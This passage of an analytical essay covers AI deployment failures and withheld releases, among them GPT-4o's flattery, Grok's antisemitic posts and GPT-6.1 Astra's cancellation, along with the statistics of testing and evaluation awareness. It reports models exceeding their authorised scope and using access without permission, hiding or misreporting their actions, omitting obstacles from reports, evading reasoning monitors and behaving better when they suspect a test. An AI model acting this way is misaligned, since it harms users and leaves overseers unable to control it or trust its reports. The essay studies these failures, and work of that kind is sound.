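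OpenAI promised to block future launches over behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It also began adding tests for this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance, so it could hardly claim that users had accepted a disclosed risk.

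OpenAI also took the failure as support for learning from use, writing that it "can't predict every issue" and that real use helps it spot subtle ones. It did learn how many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. But it already knew the model might flatter people, and it could have tested for that before the release.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that ran before Grok processed a post, accidentally restoring old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to match the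 tone of the post it was answering, so it tended to answer hateful posts with more hate.

Staff noticed the problem the next morning, and xAI disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. xAI said it normally tests the whole chatbot before releasing changes, but did not say whether it had done so for this update. It later added more pre-release checks.

xAI had good reason to test Grok for antisemitism. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, says that in May Grok expressed scepticism that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and promised that nobody would be able to alter Grok's instructions without a review. In July, according to the letter, Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. The members of Congress who signed the letter asked what had become of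 the promise, and whether xAI tested its updates for antisemitism at all.

The cause is also less certain than xAI suggested. PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed the old code that came back a few days later. If the earlier change contributed, the failure partly resulted from what xAI had asked for.

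The people Grok insulted bore the harm, whether or not they used Grok. They were mainly Jews, but Maginative reports that Grok also made offensive comments about Polish politicians, and that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan.

### Forgetful code and goblins

Two postmortems from April 2026 describe milder failures that were harder to foresee. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, to three changes. One change, on 4 March, reduced how long the model reasoned by default. Anthropic's tests showed slightly worse answers, but it considered the gain in speed worth it. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. Another, on 16 April, instructed the model to keep its answers short. This made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction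 four days later.

The third change, on 26 March, contained a bug. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the tool was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once. Instead it did so at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated reviewers, several kinds of test, and the staff who used the tool all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

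Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the faulty code shipped, so it is hard to say that Anthropic neglected an obvious check. The instruction to keep answers short is easier to criticise. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a problem, but one test in a broader set, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to these instructions, and plans to roll out gradually any change that might make the model less intelligent.

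The hardest failure to foresee was that OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, which the company explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, which did not look alarming at the time, and rose again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

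While training the Nerdy personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures such as goblins. The habit spread to answers outside that personality, probably helped by OpenAI's reuse of some of the model's own answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI could have checked for sudden changes in vocabulary, even though nobody would have thought to test for goblins specifically. It already knew from GPT-4o that a new reward can have unwanted effects.

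### Precautions the companies already knew about

| Case | What changed | Tests run or skipped | Warnings | Detection and reversal | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Order-routing code | Staged installation, but no second check and no retest of old code | 97 emails, a costly error in 2011 | Noticed at the opening, stopped after 45 minutes | Knight, some other investors |
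| CrowdStrike, 2024 | File describing attacks | Tests with wildcards only, no staged release | None mentioned | File withdrawn in 78 minutes, 99% recovery in about ten days | Airlines, banks, healthcare |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Database permissions | Gradual database change, but no staged release of the file | None mentioned | Noticed in 3 to 11 minutes, mostly fixed in three hours | Websites and their visitors |
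| GPT-4o, 2025 | Rewards and other training changes | Stored tests, safety tests and A/B test, but none for flattery | Testers' unease, earlier discussions | Three days to notice, about two more to reverse | Users, especially vulnerable ones |
| Grok, 2025 | Code that supplied instructions | Unclear for this update | Holocaust remarks in May | Noticed the next morning, off after 16 hours | Jews and other people it insulted |
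| Claude Code, 2026 | Thinking time, stored reasoning, length of answers | Reviews, tests and staff use | Users' complaints | 4 to 34 days per change | Paying users |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Reward for a playful style | No test for verbal habits | Rise in November | About four months to trace | Hardly anyone |

In the first five cases, the company left out a precaution that it already used elsewhere, was studying or had promised. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code. CrowdStrike already tested its main software with random and malformed input, but tested the faulty template this way only after the crash. Some Cloudflare teams released settings gradually, OpenAI had researchers working on problems close to flattery, and xAI had promised in May to review changes to Grok's instructions. None of these companies needed a scientific breakthrough to prevent the failure,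 or at least make it much smaller.

The companies seem to have skipped the precautions partly because the changes looked minor. Even afterwards, CrowdStrike stressed that its file was "configuration data" and not code, though it could still crash a computer. Cloudflare was changing database permissions. OpenAI expected a subtle update, and later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. It would be safer to base the amount of checking on how many people a change will reach, and how fast, than on how big it looks to the engineer making it.

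### What operators leave out

Companies wrote the main account in six of these seven cases, and they chose how much to tell. In its first post about GPT-4o, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but did not mention the uneasy testers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog entry named after OpenAI's second post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled criticising the first as "relatively thin" and said he thought the second resembled a good postmortem of an outage. If OpenAI had published only the first post, outsiders would have thought the failure much harder to foresee than it was.

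A regulator has its own bias. The SEC was enforcing a rule about controls, so it looked for missing ones. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Since companies seldom investigate successful releases, a skipped check can also look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a company skips three of 20 sensible checks at every release. After a failure, investigators will find three missing checks, and one of them will often look like the cause. But they would also have found three after any successful release. Postmortems of failed releases therefore can't show how often skipping a check leads to failure, or how many failures the other checks prevented.

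A cheap precaution may be worth taking even if we don't know how often it prevents a failure. Suppose a second technician spends half an hour, at $100 an hour, checking each installation, and this prevents one loss like Knight's in every 100,000 installations. The checks would cost $5 million and save $460 million. We would need much better evidence to justify a precaution that delays every release by three months.

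### Cook and Perrow on unavoidable failure

People who say that failure is unavoidable can cite *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) by Richard Cook, a doctor who studied medical accidents. It is a short list of observations about hospitals, power stations and similar systems. Such systems have many layers of defence, so a single fault rarely causes a disaster. They also always contain some faults, because removing them all would cost too much and every change introduces new ones. Disasters occur when several small faults happen to combine. Cook therefore thought it was a mistake to look for one root cause, and he warned that people who know the outcome will exaggerate how easily others could have foreseen it.

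The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, however careful its operators are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and may not be able to see. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows quickly from the last, so people have little time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

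Knight's losses fit this description well. They required leftover code, a counter that somebody had moved seven years earlier, a reused flag, a missed server, unread emails and a limit that did not stop anything. Nobody could have expected an engineer to foresee that sequence. A system with 100 small faults has 161,700 possible combinations of three, far too many to test. CrowdStrike blamed a "confluence" of faults, and Anthropic's engineers struggled to find a bug that other experiments were hiding.

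Perrow also warned that safety devices make a system more complicated and can cause accidents themselves. Cloudflare's limit of 200 features was meant partly to prevent excessive memory use, but the software crashed when it reached that limit. At Knight, the attempted rollback spread the fault from one server to eight.

A company can prevent a combination of faults without predicting it. If a disaster requires six faults at once, removing any one of them is enough. A second technician who noticed the missed server would have prevented Knight's losses without knowing anything about Power Peg's history. Other precautions work against combinations that nobody has thought of. A firm-wide limit that automatically stopped trading would have contained Knight's losses whatever their cause, and a canary release would have revealed CrowdStrike's crash even to people who knew nothing about the 21st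 field.

Cook could reply that the remaining faults will eventually combine in some other way. That is a good argument against fixing only the cause of the last accident, which the SEC criticised Knight for doing after its 2011 loss. It is a weaker argument against general limits and gradual release, which also make the next failure smaller. Gradual release reduces tight coupling because it gives people time to act before a fault reaches everyone.

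These failures were hard to predict in detail, but most were avoidable. The excuse that a failure was unavoidable best fits the Claude Code bug and the goblins, which also did the least harm. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that treating bugs as inevitable lets software makers escape responsibility for them.

Perrow thought the decision to keep using a technology with unavoidable accidents should weigh how catastrophic those accidents could be against what it would cost to do without the technology. He wanted improvements where better management could make a technology safe enough, as in chemical plants. He thought society should restrict some riskier activities, such as recombinant DNA research, and abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

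## Cases in which developers held a system back

### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield of sensors and weapons, many of them in space, that would shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. In 1985 the office in charge invited David Parnas, a prominent computer scientist who had long advised the US Navy, to join a panel on the shield's computing for $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned that June. He gave his reasons in eight short essays, published the same year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, and argued that nobody should rely on the shield, which did not yet exist.

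Parnas began by explaining how software differs from most other engineering. If a bridge holds 50 tonnes and also holds 60, it will almost certainly hold 55, so engineers can test a few loads and trust the ones in between. A program may track 50 aircraft and 60 aircraft correctly but crash at 55, because of one wrong instruction that affects only that case. Large programs have too many possible states to test them all. In practice, Parnas wrote, software becomes reliable because people use it, it fails, and programmers fix it. He described programmers flying out to Navy ships to make repairs, and notes about bugs on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

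Programmers would have no such chance with the shield. Nobody could stage a realistic test with thousands of missiles and decoys, and the Soviet Union would try to design an attack that the programmers had not imagined. A real attack would be over in about half an hour, too soon to find and fix a bug. The country might not survive the first battle if the program needed ten before it worked properly.

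The cloud engineer's company starts from the same premise as Parnas, but concludes that it should release the model to a few customers and learn from what happens. Parnas concluded that the country should not depend on the software at all. Both can be right, because a cloud company can survive many small failures, but the missile shield would have had to work the first time.

The rest of the panel, the Eastport Group, disagreed with him. In a report that December, it judged the software feasible if the shield consisted of many battle stations working almost independently, since engineers could then test a few stations and infer how the whole shield would behave. That inference works only if the stations also fail independently. Suppose three stations each have a 10% chance of missing a missile. If their misses are independent, the missile gets past all three one time in 1,000, but if they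 run the same program and always miss together because the same decoys fool it, that rises to one time in ten.

Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed out that engineers had already built comparable systems, such as the US telephone network. But that network had become reliable through decades of daily use, which supported Parnas's argument.

Other supporters said that even a shield that let some missiles through would be useful, because an attacker who expected to lose half his missiles might not attack. Parnas was answering Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and nobody would give up their own missiles for a shield they could not trust. His argument is weaker against the more modest aim of deterring an attack, since a Soviet planner could not have been sure that the software would fail either.

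The programme carried on without him. The United States never built the full shield, largely because of its cost and the end of the Cold War, so nobody found out whether the software would have worked.

### GPT-2, released in four steps

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a version with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and shared some of them with outside researchers before their public release.

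*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes what OpenAI and outside researchers learned before the full GPT-2 model was released. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. By November 2019, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

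Two recent graduates of Brown University had already released their own copy of the full model in August, having trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy it, but decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI and others.

The lack of misuse could mean that the staged release worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The Brown copy is evidence for the second explanation, because spammers could have used it from August and apparently did not. OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse to expect, but several years early. In 2024 it reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its much stronger models, and that none had reached a large audience.

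Waiting was also cheap for OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2 and had no product that depended on the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had developed. It did not intend to release the model to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible because the model was so good at cyberattacks. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected technology partners, who could use the model to strengthen their defences before less responsible developers had anything as capable.

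Anthropic was therefore assuming that rivals would catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a meaningful step up in cybersecurity, but OpenAI gave its highest danger rating only to its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, explains that with the right tools Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model that day to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days.

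The public got a roughly comparable model from OpenAI 149 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The comparison is loose because the companies rate danger on different scales and OpenAI restricted the public version. According to The Next Web (2026), that version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate an attack), and other safety systems can stop work that looks like hacking. Only vetted security teams were to get a version that refuses less.

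Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April is the best available test of the claim that rivals will ship a similar system anyway. A rival released one, Astra, within five months. That would still have been a poor reason to release Mythos Preview in April, because a delay can prevent harm if somebody uses it to prepare. Suppose Anthropic's partners used the model to find 3,000 serious flaws and repaired 20 a day. They would have repaired 2,980 by the time Astra came out, whereas attackers with the model in April would have found all 3,000 open.

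Axios reports that OpenAI, the rival, also slowed Astra's release for more safety testing once it saw how dangerous the model's hacking skills might be. OpenAI paused a large training run while it introduced new safety and security requirements, and restarted the run on 28 August. People who say that someone less careful will ship by spring should name the developer, give a rough date, and say whether that developer will remove the most dangerous abilities first.

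Five months of private access helps a hospital less if its software supplier was not among the partners, or if the hospital takes a year to install updates. By announcing the model, Anthropic also let its competitors know it was possible to build one, and nobody knows whether this made them work faster.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards in internal tests (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

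Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions truthfully. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission, and had tried to hide what it had or had not done (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

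Both faults may have come from an improvement. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). For example, a more persistent assistant that cannot book a meeting room may find a colleague's password in an old email and use it to book the room, instead of giving up and saying so.

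The faults are also worse together than apart. Suppose users give a model a million tasks a day, and it exceeds its authority in 0.1% of them and hides 5% of those violations. Users will miss 50 violations a day. If both rates double, they will miss 200. Many developers rely on users or engineers to notice failures quickly, which is harder when a model misreports its work.

The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, the rate at which GPT-6 Astra tried to exceed its authorised scope in testing was zero, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. Even one attempt by Astra's successor would therefore count as a decline, so "worse than its predecessor" could describe a small lapse or a large one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, noted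 that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Baronchelli still thought the decision was obviously right, and compared it to a carmaker refusing to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because no developer can yet promise an agent that never oversteps its bounds. But people would expect a carmaker to explain why it was selling new brakes that it knew were worse than last year's.

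OpenAI gave up a launch that it could have announced at its developer conference the next day. It also had a reason to want to look responsible, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington that same day. Waiting was easier because GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old, and the cancellation did not stop OpenAI from publishing a system card for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

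Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed the decision but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem. OpenAI would need evidence that the improvement held outside those tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's summary gives no separate result for staying within scope. In it, OpenAI reports that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving work as agents. On truthful reporting, OpenAI says they were "more likely to omit known obstacles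 when reporting their work".

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one of the two areas that had led to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. This may have been reasonable, because leaving an obstacle out of a report is usually less serious than hiding an unauthorised action, and the decline may have been smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's. But without comparable figures for the cancelled model, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard or OpenAI lowered it.

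The similar scores are also less reassuring than they look. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and he takes a merely similar score as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

### Anthropic delays its next model

In 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody could stop AI progress. On 30 November 2026, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had slowed its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused general release of new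 frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped training. But a delay has other purposes. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making the model harder to steal, the model will be safer whenever it arrives. The value of the delay depends mostly on what the company gets done by January.

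### The employees' doubts and Anthropic's reply

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

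Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what share of the staff agrees, and people with serious worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the sources know more about the unreleased models than any outsider. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

One proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies that build them. Anthropic's spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. A serious security incident in 2026 involved an unreleased model in internal testing, so Anthropic is right that holding back a release does not remove the danger.

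The reply does not address the employees' main worry. A model that is dangerous inside the company will usually be dangerous outside it, where millions more people can misuse it. If staff cannot control a model in their own tests, that is a reason to restrict its internal use as well, and perhaps to stop training it. The spokesperson came close to accepting this. They said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to the pretraining delay. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

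Keeping a model internal also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. The company can use the model for research and to build its successor, while schools, governments and independent researchers cannot see what capabilities to expect. Iterative deployment would at least have let them encounter the weaker version first.

### Who could afford to say no

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that they cannot fully predict any of their models, but neither gave this as the reason for holding one back. OpenAI cited GPT-2's convincing text and GPT-6.1 Astra's worse results on two tests, and Anthropic cited Mythos Preview's unusual skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic's training delay is a partial exception, since Amodei tied it to security and alignment in general. The managers of the British hedge fund, however, refused a profitable-looking model simply because nobody could explain it.

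A developer that holds a model back only when it finds a specific fault will release any model whose faults it has not measured. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, so it had no score that could have led it to hold back that month's update to GPT-4o. The companies also chose to announce or confirm these cases, and nobody outside knows how many other models they have quietly dropped, or how many they released after a similar result.

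A developer must also be able to afford the delay. Anthropic had other models to sell when it restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had a new flagship when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A start-up with one product and enough money for three months would find the same decision much harder. Parnas could afford to give up his $1,000 a day, but he had no power to stop the programme. Most employees who worry about releasing the newest models probably have no more power than he did.

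## What testing and gradual release can and cannot reveal

Two bad test results gave OpenAI an easy reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. When a model passes its tests, the company has to decide how much to trust the result. A simple formula applies in the best case, where the tests are a fair sample of real use and the company notices every failure.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system fails in any one conversation. If conversations are independent, the chance of n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is therefore evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves

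(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If a company runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. With 100 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, since 3 in 10,000 is only the highest rate that the tests have not ruled out.

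Gradual release can reveal much rarer failures than testing can. Releasing the model to 1% of users for a day adds a million conversations. If none of them contains a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 3 in a million, or 300 failures a day after full release. If the model instead fails 3 times in 10,000 conversations, it will fail about 300 times on that first day, and the company can withdraw it before it reaches the other 99% of users.

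| Clean conversations | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (tests) | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million (1% of users for a day) | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 7 million (1% of users for a week) | 3 in 7 million | 43 |
| 100 million (all users for a day) | 3 in 100 million | 3 |
| 3 billion (all users for 30 days) | 1 in a billion | 0.1 |

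A single failure weakens the evidence only modestly, raising the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Repairing the failure weakens it more, because the repaired model is strictly a new system and its count starts again at zero. A company that updates its model every two weeks never reaches the last row of the table.

### Disasters too rare to test for

A company might tolerate 300 rude replies a day, but not 300 disasters. To rule out a disaster rate above one in a billion, it needs about three billion conversations without a disaster. If the true rate is one in a billion, that many conversations will produce three disasters on average, so the company can collect the evidence only by running the risk it wants to measure. Similarly, showing that something happens less than once in ten years of full use takes 30 years of full use in which it never happens.

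Aviation engineers aim to keep failures that could destroy an airliner below about one in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how much testing it would take to show that software meets that standard. A billion hours of testing would take about 114,000 years on one computer and more than a century on 1,000 computers.

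Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, but this still requires very long tests. The second is to have several teams each write their own version of the program, so that the correct versions outvote a faulty one. This helps enormously if the versions fail independently, but confirming that they do would require another test too long to run. The Eastport Group's defence of the missile shield also relied on the assumption that separate battle stations would fail independently.

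Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. For that person, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of surviving the next million.

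Before testing begins, most engineers already know how simple the design is, how carefully the team worked and how earlier products behaved. Littlewood and Strigini accepted all this as evidence, but argued that it could not support a claimed failure rate anywhere near one in a billion.

Airlines flew software-controlled aircraft anyway, and flying became very safe. So these results show that whoever approved the software must have relied on engineering judgement as well as test statistics, not that the software was dangerous. There is less to judge in an opaque model, so outside limits, such as an agent's permissions, matter more.

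Self-driving cars pose a milder version of the problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three again gives this figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

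Reported crashes of all kinds are far more common than fatal ones, at 190 per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a car crashes less often than that. Inferring the rate of a rare harm from that of a common one is reasonable where the rare harm is a worse version of the common one. A car that seldom hits anything probably seldom kills anyone. The inference is much weaker for a chatbot, which may never be rude to a customer and still explain how to make a poison.

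### When a clean run means less than it seems

Testers often write 100 scenarios and then generate 100 variations of each. If all the variations of a scenario pass or fail together, the 10,000 conversations contain no more information than 100 would. Even if every conversation passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3 in 100, at 95% confidence.

Users also differ from testers, and from one another. A million conversations with the first 1% of users might include 100 in Welsh. If none of the million contains a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in a million for users as a whole, but still about 3% for Welsh speakers. The same problem applies to any group that makes up a tiny share of the traffic, such as people in a mental-health crisis. Attackers search for failures deliberately, so their conversations are not a random sample. Someone who tries 100,000 wordings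 until one gets past the safeguards can post it online, and a failure that had occurred once in 100,000 attempts then happens whenever anyone pastes that wording in.

The company must also notice the failures. If reviewers catch only one in five, the limit rises from 3/n to 15/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed one. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems. It found three, but the search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

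Nobody can read that many transcripts, so developers commonly have one AI model check another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. The report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make such checking possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A model's record may therefore look cleaner even if its failure rate stays the same.

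### Models that suspect a test

The sum also holds only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings AISI published on 2 December 2026.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and can believe it without acting any differently. In the worst case, though, the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose such a model otherwise misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations and never in real use. Only 400 of 10,000 tests could then reveal the misbehavior, and the chance that none of them does is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. At 100 million conversations a day, the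 company would then think it had limited failures to 30,000 a day, when there would actually be about 100,000.

Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts, an automated judge connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

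In a small experiment, a related model, Fable 5.2, behaved better when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into one, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk given a year earlier, reported a similar pattern, in which covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they added it.

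OpenAI researchers, by contrast, found that models did worse in tests than in comparable real work. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six showed this gap, and it was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Telling it a purpose for the test changed the score substantially, in one direction if the purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong.

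The two sets of results may be compatible, because peralice's extra sentence told the model roughly what the benchmark measured, as well as that it was a benchmark. A model that treats the task as a hacking contest might ignore a warning that it would follow at work, while one that treats the task as a test of its conduct will behave well. So a company cannot correct for this by lowering every test score by a fixed amount, since it may not know whether the tests make the model look better or worse than it is in use. Running ten times as many tests will not help either if the model treats them all as likely tests.

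The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, including making tests resemble real use. OpenAI has tried to do this by building tests from real conversations, while an Anthropic-led team has tried to get more information from each artificial test.

### Forecasting failures before release

An ordinary test records whether a model gave a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely a question is to get one, which it calls the question's elicitation probability. A model's output is partly random, so a question that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Two questions can both get refusals in a test even if the chance of a harmful answer is one in 50 for the first and one in a billion for the second.

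Most of the risk comes from the few most dangerous questions, so Jones and colleagues studied how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of questions grows. They found that if Q(n) is the elicitation probability exceeded by only one question in n, −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), plot the ten highest scores on a graph where the power law should appear as a straight line, and extend the line to larger n.

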